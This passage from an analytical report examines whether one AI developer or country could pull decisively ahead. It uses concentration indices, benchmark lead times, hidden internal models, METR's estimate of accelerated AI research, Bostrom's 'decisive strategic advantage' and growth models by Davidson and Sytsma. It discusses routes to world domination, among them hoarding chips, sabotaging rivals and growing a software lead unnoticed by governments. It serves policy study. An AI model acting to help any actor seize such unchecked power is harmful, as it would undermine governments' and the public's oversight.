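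Grouping the models by developer gives a much higher HHI. On the same assumption, Anthropic led for 64% of the time, OpenAI for 22% and Google for 14%, for an HHI of about 4,760. (Other ways of dividing the spring days give anything from 3,950 to 7,280.) The HHI also depends on the period chosen. From January to the end of May, the HHI over developers is about 3,660. After that, Anthropic led on 159 of 171 days, and the HHI is about 8,690 (this report's calculations). In four of the six changes of leader in those later months, one Anthropic model replaced another.

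In 2026, the lead has changed hands often among models but much less often among developers. Anthropic stayed on top for a long time, but its margin didn't grow. From June onwards, its new leading models were 5, 2, 5, 1 and 5 points ahead of the next developer. About a week after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts five points above GPT-6 Astra. Its score of 62 cut Anthropic's margin to three points.

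Among models that answer without first reasoning at length, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. The next four records lasted 40, 34, 38 and 96 days (this report's calculations from Epoch's table of record-setting models). GPT-4's lead of nearly a year therefore didn't prevent a competitor from overtaking it. A similar lead could be harder to overcome now, because current models do a good deal of the work of building their successors, while GPT-4 could do little of it.

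### When the test picks the winner

Comparing scores over a year is risky because Artificial Analysis revises its tests. Raschka, who keeps dated copies of the results, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September.

Revising an index can also change how models rank. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Fable 5.1. On v5, GPT-6 Astra came second with 57, while Fable 5.1 wasn't in the top three and so scored at most 55. GPT-6 Astra now led by at least two points because the tests were different. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index also puts GPT-6 Astra ahead, by 166 to 164, although Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

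If v5 had been in use all along, OpenAI would have been first from 3 to 22 September, and the HHI over developers since the end of May would be about 6,880 instead of 8,690 (this report's calculation). Some, but not all, of Anthropic's run at the top depended on which tests Artificial Analysis was using.

Counting the tests that each developer leads avoids relying on a single total. At the launch of v5, six different models led at least one of the nine tests. Using the index's weights, Anthropic's models led on 55% of the index, OpenAI's on 25%, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's on 10%, and Google's and Meta's on 5% each, which gives an HHI of 3,800. One day later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on four tests. If the leaders of the other five stayed the same, Google's share rose to 45%, Anthropic's fell to 30% and the HHI fell to 3,150 (this report's calculations). These swings are far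 too large for a model that was one point better overall. Winner-takes-all counts exaggerate small differences, as does measuring time in first place.

On the science tests, which matter most for a local takeoff, two developers shared the lead in November. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on computer-based scientific research tasks, and Fable 5.2 on research-level physics.

A developer can also raise its score by letting its model work longer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task on the index, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon takes about 21 minutes, costs $6.44 and scores four points less. Part of Anthropic's lead in November may therefore have come from using more computing power on each answer.

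### Staying on the frontier of price and quality

Economists compare models on price and quality together. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good and also cheaper. Several models can be on the frontier at once, and the best of them is the most expensive. Repeating the comparison at different dates shows how long each model stays there. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that models typically stay on the frontier for only a few months. The OECD took up the finding in 2026.

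The pattern continued in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score 75 days after Artificial Analysis first tested Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Gemini 4 Neon, on roughly its second-highest setting, matched Gemini 4 Carbon after 21 days at less than half the cost.

In both cases the developer displaced its own model. If a company replaced its best model every six weeks and never lost the lead, each model would stay on the frontier only briefly, yet that company would be the most likely to pull away from its rivals. Short stays benefit customers, who get the same quality at a lower price, but they are evidence against a local takeoff only when a rival causes them. The study would be more useful here if it followed developers instead of models. In mid-November, most of the models on the frontier for cost per task were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's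 and Meta's.

### How many months the followers need

Lead time is a more direct measure. Among the top American developers, it was between one and three months in the second half of 2026. Google passed Opus 5.5 after 36 days, and OpenAI passed it after 56. GPT-6 Astra, released 86 days after Fable 5, matched it on coding but was still one point behind on the general index (this report's calculations from the dates above).

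Estimates of how far China trails the United States vary, mainly because they rely on different tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models nearly closed in 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, one point more than Opus 4.8, the leader at the end of May, which suggests a lag of about two months. Three months later, its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the index, 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model had been 3 points.

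The new tests are harder and more of them are private, so developers have less chance to prepare their models for them. If Chinese developers had relied more on such preparation, the 12-point gap is the better guide. v5 may also happen to emphasize skills that American developers have concentrated on.

Dividing a lead in points by an estimate of how fast scores rise gives the lead in months. OpenAI's best score rose by 5 points in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 2 points a month. The top score rose faster, from 59 for Opus 5.5 (after a small revision) to 65 for Fable 5.2 in 48 days, or about 3.8 a month.

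| Comparison on v5, 27 October 2026 | Gap in points | Gap in months at 3.8 points a month | Gap in months at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Best closed model and best model with downloadable weights | 26 | 7 | 13 |

This report calculated the figures in months, which are rough because scores may have risen at a different pace earlier in the year. The first gap is an upper limit for China as a whole, since another Chinese developer could have had a better closed model. The second gap is larger because Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Releasing them would cut the lead of closed models over open ones to 12 points or less without any new research. Anyone who quotes that lead should therefore say whether announced models count.

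Epoch AI's older averages are similar. It estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best ones by about three months, and in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. By the v5 scores and Epoch AI's average, Chinese developers trail the American leaders by more than those leaders trail one another, though Kimi K3's lag of about two months in July was no longer than the lags among the American leaders. If the longer estimates are right, a local takeoff at one American developer would at first leave its American rivals less far behind than Chinese developers, and the American rivals would have a better chance of catching up.

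### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures describe models that developers have chosen to show, so they leave out some of the strongest. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld the methods.

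Both companies therefore had models that could do valuable work before any ranking included them. But each found weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither was far ahead in this field. This isn't strong evidence, since one could have had its result for months before the other caught up.

Even a released model may be a limited version of what its developer has. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, the safeguards passed some requests to weaker models, which wrote about 4% of the output. That probably lowered the model's score only a little, but the effect would be much larger in areas the safeguards cover, such as cybersecurity.

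Release delays can hide a lead in a simple way. Suppose the leading developer uses a new model internally for some months before releasing it, and the follower does the same. Then

internal lead time = public lead time + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the public lead is two months, and the leader waits five months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the internal lead is 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 months. The public lead could stay at two months while the internal lead grew, if the leader's release delays grew by the same amount. Equal delays cancel out, so the existence of unreleased models isn't by itself a reason to think the rankings are misleading. The public lead understates the internal lead only when the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do.

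The best outside evidence on progress inside a developer comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate that on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear test of success, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research, the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe.

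Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so the estimate is hard for anyone else to check. If Anthropic was right about that risk, it knew something in October that its rivals didn't and that would have helped them.

A developer that doubles its pace of progress widens its lead only if the others speed up less. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and now makes as much progress in one month as it used to make in two. If its rival still works at the old pace, the lead after a year is 2 + 12 = 14 months of old-pace progress. If the rival has sped up by 80%, the lead is 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 months. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its result is compatible with both cases. OpenAI's internal use of AI agents was also growing very fast, which makes it less likely that OpenAI is still working at the old pace, but nobody has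 measured its progress in the same way.

The public record is fairly strong evidence that no developer was pulling away in 2026, at least for models finished by early autumn. If Anthropic had been progressing twice as fast as its rivals since the spring, and had released its models as promptly as they did, its lead should have widened by November. Instead, OpenAI and Google kept catching up within weeks or months.

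It is much weaker evidence about the models they were using internally in December. If the pace doubled in the summer, released models might not have shown it yet, and a developer that expected its lead to become valuable would have had a reason to wait longer before releasing models. The public could rule out a growing hidden lead if each developer disclosed METR's measure of its pace and the date its staff first used each new model. Outsiders had the pace measure for one developer, with most of the supporting evidence redacted.

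## Why being first can be worth more than a share suggests

An HHI describes how several actors divide a total at one moment, so it can't show whether a developer two months behind the leader is about to catch up or has already lost for good. A takeoff may instead depend on who first crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which what an AI can do for its owner changes sharply. The usual example is an AI that can do all of a developer's research without human help. If one developer had such a system in March and another in June, an index calculated in February wouldn't reflect that gap. By July the index might have returned to its February value, even if the first developer had used its lead to do something its rival couldn't undo.

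The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of the problem in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book. If some resource suddenly became far more important, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%. Its contribution to an HHI would rise from 0.0001 points to 8,100, although it owned nothing new. Christiano thought this unlikely, and pointed out that the change would have to be a surprise, because investors who saw it coming would bid for the resource in advance. Much of that bidding has now happened, since Anthropic alone has promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

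### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it gives an actor "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". This is a far stronger condition than having most of a market. The actor must have an advantage over every army and government on Earth as well as over other AI developers, and must be able to use it for one purpose. As KatjaGrace notes, AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if different copies worked for different owners.

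The term describes an ability that its holder may never use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, stresses this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The leading faction might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over the world, or it might try and fail through bad luck, so a local takeoff can happen without leading to world domination.

According to KatjaGrace, Bostrom expects a project to gain a decisive advantage if its lead over the next project is big enough. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that length matters more if takeoff is faster. A second project could begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be hopelessly inferior when the first reached superintelligence.

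In the same guide, Christiano replies that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a better method still does less research than everyone else combined. By Christiano's estimate, a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This argument has weakened since 2014 because the leading developers have grown. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $84 billion a year, so reaching the same target would require a still enormous 120-fold increase in productivity, or about seven doublings instead of thirteen (this report's calculation, which ignores growth in the world economy).

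### The same lead at different speeds

How long seven doublings would take depends on the speed of progress. Let L be the lead time in months and D the time in which capability doubles. If both developers follow the same path, L months apart, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

Capability has no natural unit, so D has to refer to something countable, such as how much research a developer's AI systems do in a month. In the next table, the lead stays at three months and only the doubling time changes.

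| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader ÷ follower | Shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.2 | 54 and 46 | 5,040 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 | 59 and 41 | 5,150 |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 | 67 and 33 | 5,560 |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 | 89 and 11 | 8,025 |
| Half a month | 6 | 64 | 98.5 and 1.5 | 9,700 |

These are this report's calculations. The follower is three months behind in every row, so the rows differ only because of the doubling time. The HHI rises most when doubling times are already short. It gains only about 500 points as the doubling time falls from a year to three months, then almost 2,500 as it falls to one month. For the leader to be 120 times as capable as a follower three months behind, its capability would need to double every 13 days.

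The advantage is also temporary unless the leader uses its three-month lead to do something lasting, such as buying most of the world's chips or sabotaging its rivals. Otherwise, if progress stopped at some natural limit, the follower would reach it three months later and the HHI would fall back to 5,000.

Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to gradual takeoffs in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argues that a short lead could be decisive if technology changes fast enough, even if sceptics are right that growth will be continuous and spread among many projects, with some rival always only slightly behind. Since the industrial revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years has plausibly been enough to defeat a competitor. If change ran 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be 3 to 0.3 years.

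The lower figure is about three and a half months, not much longer than the one to three months that separated the top American developers in the second half of 2026. But the rule applies to technology as a whole, including weapons and factories, and there is no sign that these are improving a hundred times faster than they used to. The 30-year figure is also a rough judgement about military history, so the rule is more useful for understanding how lead time and speed interact than for predicting when a lead becomes decisive.

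### A threshold can be gradual

All this is less worrying if there is no sharp threshold to cross. An earlier study of takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, estimated how much more training is needed to get from an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do them all. It measured training in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

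Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and each factor of ten adds an equal number of tasks (both assumptions are invented). If the gap is four factors of ten, which is the best guess, crossing it takes four years, and a follower three months behind can do 95% of tasks when the leader reaches 100%. If the gap is only one factor of ten, crossing it takes a year and the follower can do 80%. In both cases the follower can do most of what the leader can.

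Automating the last few per cent of the work could still matter a great deal. If people must do 5% of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly the AI does the rest. If they must do 20%, the limit is five times. (These are this report's calculations, which assume that all tasks used to take equally long and that nobody can skip any.) A developer whose AI does all the work has no such limit and can go as fast as its chips allow. Smooth growth in the number of automated tasks can therefore produce a rather sudden jump in speed at the end. Whether it does depends on how far a developer can reorganise its research to avoid the tasks its AI can't do.

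### A race with one winner

Economists often describe contests with a formula that turns effort into a chance of winning. With compute as the effort, developer i's chance of being first across the threshold is

cᵢ^r ÷ (c₁^r + c₂^r + … + cₙ^r)

where cᵢ is its compute and r determines how strongly the contest favours the biggest. When r is 1, each chip works like a lottery ticket, so a developer's chance equals its share of compute. A higher r gives the leader more than its share. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's median compute estimates for December 2025.

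| r | OpenAI (%) | Google DeepMind (%) | Anthropic (%) | Meta (%) | SpaceXAI (%) | HHI of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 2,220 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 2,690 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 3,730 |
| 10 | 71 | 27 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 5,790 |

These chances are this report's own calculations, and they are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows r for AI. An HHI of 3,730 here means that if the same race were run twice, there would be about a 37% chance of the same developer winning both times. After the race, the winner has 100% of first place, whatever r was.

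If progress consists of many small innovations, as Robin Hanson believes, a small advantage in compute can make a developer much more likely to win. Suppose two developers share nothing, and one has 10% more compute and so completes research steps 10% faster on average, at random intervals. If a single breakthrough decides the race, the larger developer wins 52% of the time. If the race takes 100 steps, luck partly averages out and it wins about 75% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 11. With 1,000 steps, it wins 98% of the time.

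Compared with one big innovation, many small ones make the winner easier to predict but shorten its lead. If 1,000 steps take the larger developer two years, the smaller one typically finishes about two and a half months later. With a single random breakthrough, the loser has no partial progress to build on, so its expected wait after losing is as long as it was at the start (this report's calculations). Hanson's position is still reassuring if little depends on a lead of two or three months.

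A high r also magnifies errors in the data. If DeepMind's compute was at the top of Epoch AI's interval and the other estimates were right, its chance rises from 26% to 36% when r is 1, but from 34% to 77% when r is 4. Estimating r would require a list of past races, such as the first model to pass a given test, with every entrant's research compute at the time. There have been few such races, and developers rarely disclose their compute. A developer with better algorithms can also beat one with more chips, so past winners might not reveal much about r.

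Developers' beliefs about r matter even if they are wrong. If OpenAI adds 10% to its compute, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points when r is 1 and by more than nine when r is 4 (this report's calculation). A developer that believes r is high therefore has much more reason to spend and hurry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the same incentive among states. They think an all-out race would be driven by the expectation that whoever is first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Being first would be worth less if a state could survive being second, and they propose making the American AI industry more resilient, borrowing from the arrangements that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

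### Growth that depends on size

In the contest, the prize goes to whoever crosses a line. Tom Davidson describes a way to win without one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks that AI able to do both mental and physical work could make growth itself speed up, because a country could turn output into more AI labour, which produces more output. (Most economists don't expect a large acceleration, as Davidson acknowledges.) In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

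dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value, t is time and k is a constant. A larger economy grows faster, so it pulls further ahead and then grows faster still. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of output and everyone else, acting as one economy, has 40%.

| Leader's growth since the start | Everyone else's growth | Leader's share (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
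| None | None | 60 | 5,200 |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67 | 5,560 |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86 | 7,550 |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98 | 9,620 |

The starting shares are invented, and the results are this report's calculations. The leader stays the same number of years ahead, so this is the lead-time model again, with a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than a rival's. At today's growth of 3% a year, it is 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is enough for seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

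In Davidson's basic argument, the largest economy wins however small its share. Trade is the first complication, because if the leader has 25% of world output and the others trade freely with one another, they form a block with 75% and outgrow the leader. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, however the rest is divided. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. Multiplying the American economy by eight relative to the rest would raise its share from 25% to about 73%. Britain's example is weak support for this, because its share started at about 1%, took four centuries to rise and stopped at 8%.

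Leaders also depend on others for things they can't make, such as chip-printing machines. Davidson answers that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. If every country's output fell to a third, the shares would stay the same. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader starts with 60% and its output falls to a third while everyone else's falls only to two-thirds, it ends up with 43%, which is less than half (this report's calculation). A leader whose growth depends on imported chips could easily be hit harder than the countries that make them.

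If 51 of 100 equal members form a coalition to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer a rule against such coalitions. Davidson finds this less worrying for a single country, because its government can stop its regions from breaking away.

Anthropic's compute grew fastest among AI developers in 2025, even though it started the year in fourth place. This is evidence against size-driven growth so far, but not evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

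### Diffusion and hoarding

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it easier for others to build similar systems. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere, which would put many of the new machines outside the United States. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

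The value of being first depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with invention. If the leader's AI does a decade of research in a month, and a follower's engineers still need a year to take a product apart and understand it, the product will be long obsolete when they finish. If the follower's AI is almost as good as the leader's, copying may speed up nearly as much, so diffusion is strongest when the lead is already short.

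A leader can also benefit from diffusion while refusing to contribute to it. If it can use everyone else's work, it doesn't need to out-invent all the others combined, which the sceptics paraphrased in Kokotajlo (2019) doubt any single project could do. Suppose five developers each make 20% of all innovations, and four publish theirs while one keeps its own secret. The secretive developer can use every innovation, while the others can use only 80%, so they fall three months further behind each year (this report's calculation). The HHI over innovations stays at 2,000.

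The advantage disappears if all five keep their work secret, and it reverses if the other four share only with one another. Since late 2022, frontier developers have been much closer to the first case, so each has mainly its own innovations to use, plus leaks and published research. Under those conditions, a new lead is more likely to come from faster internal research than from free-riding.

### When feedback beats diffusion

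Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the think tank RAND, has worked out when a gap grows and when it fades. The model in Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows two economies, a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap between them in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving out shortages of hardware and the initial head start, the equations are

rate of change of x = −ax + βz

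rate of change of z = ρx − bz

The constants a and b measure how fast the two gaps close by themselves, for example through copying. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. If a and b are positive, both gaps eventually close when βρ is less than ab and widen when βρ is greater than ab. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a lead that is equal in quality and use halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, it doubles about every seven years (this report's calculation, with invented constants). Two industries could have the same HHI today and differ only in these constants.

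A leader can therefore pull away even if its AI doesn't improve itself and its technology leaks steadily. If better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, and this effect outweighs diffusion, a becomes negative and the gap always widens.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with the constants drawn at random from wide ranges, and the gap closed in only 20 to 24% of them. This is not a forecast, because five-eighths of the range for a is negative, so the leader pulls away by assumption in most runs. The simulations are more useful for showing the effect of the head start. Extending it from three months to two years hardly changed how often the gap closed, which in this model depends on feedback. But the longer head start did put the leader further ahead. The proportion of runs in which the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% to 62% (in the version where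 investment adjusts quickly).

A short companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, accepts that commanding leads in technology have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. But it argues that a follower could match the leader's best model and still fall behind economically, if the leader used its own model far more widely and invested the proceeds in hardware.

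### Whether others would let it happen

Rivals and governments would respond to a growing lead. In further simulations, Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The response combined restrictions on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's expansion. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where the leader's AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in only 12% of the cases where it did. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The 93% figure is based on only about 80 simulated cases, and the model leaves out alliances and war.

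Davidson also sets aside military intervention, though it may be the strongest check on a leader's power. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons stop the United States from dictating to it. A leader with 99% of world output would still lack Bostrom's decisive advantage until it could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons or no longer had to fear them.

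A single company is easier to stop than a country, since its own government can seize its chips. Davidson still considers it possible, though unlikely, that one AI company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. Suppose it bought $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build copies of themselves, and had nine months before a rival caught up. Doubling every month would bring it to $512 trillion. But Davidson originally estimated that such capital would take about a year to double, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion. Even with monthly doubling, a company that started with $250 billion and had a six-month lead would reach just $16 trillion (the $1.7 trillion and $16 trillion figures are this report's calculations). Davidson later became somewhat more optimistic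 about the speed, because AI might improve greatly before the building began.

Diffusion is less of an obstacle for a company than for a country, because a company can decide as a single actor what to sell. Government intervention is more of an obstacle for a company, because the government would have months to notice it building factories, though a lead that existed only in software could grow unnoticed.

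### Measures that follow the leader

Several simple measures track these possibilities better than the HHI does. The values below come from the estimates for compute, revenue and lead times in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Recent value | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 28% of the five labs' compute, 63% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | The leader's figure and a reliable total |
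| Leader ÷ runner-up | 1.1 for compute, 1.7 for revenue | Figures for two developers, in the same unit |
| Lead time ÷ doubling time | About 0.2 to 0.5 | Dates when each developer first reached a fixed level, and repeated measurements of progress |
| Actors past a stated threshold | One for GPT-4's level in March 2023, sixteen by November 2024 | A threshold fixed in advance, and the same test for every developer |

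The third row is this report's calculation. It divides lead times of one to three months by six months, the doubling time of OpenAI's compute in recent years. Progress in algorithms would shorten the true doubling time of capability and raise the ratio.

The leader's share matters most if Davidson is right, because it then matters whether the leader holds more than half of the relevant total. But the share depends on the denominator as much as the HHI does. The ratio of leader to runner-up needs no total, only two figures, so it is the easiest measure to keep up to date. However, a 10% lead in compute looks small by this ratio whether r is 1 or 10.

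Lead time divided by doubling time is the closest measure of what a local takeoff would involve. A ratio of 0.25 means the leader is 19% ahead, while a ratio of 7 means it is 128 times as capable. Neither lead time nor doubling time is enough alone. For example, a lead that stayed at three months would look stable even if the doubling time fell from a year to a month, which would raise the ratio from 0.25 to 3. The best data would be the dates on which each developer's internal models first passed a fixed test, and regular counts of how much research its AI completes.

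The most direct way to see whether one laboratory is alone past a threshold is to count the laboratories that have passed it. With each laboratory counted equally, the HHI over those past GPT-4's level fell from 10,000 to 625 (this report's calculation). But OpenAI's time alone at that level didn't give it anything close to a decisive advantage, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the count. A more relevant threshold would be the ability to run a research programme without people.

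Sytsma warns against relying on single milestones and recommends tracking the strength of the feedback instead. The signs to watch are how fast AI use is spreading, how much of the resulting income goes into hardware, and how much the models improve with wider use. Statisticians could estimate the first two from company accounts and surveys. To measure the third, a developer would have to train similar models with and without data from its customers and publish the difference.
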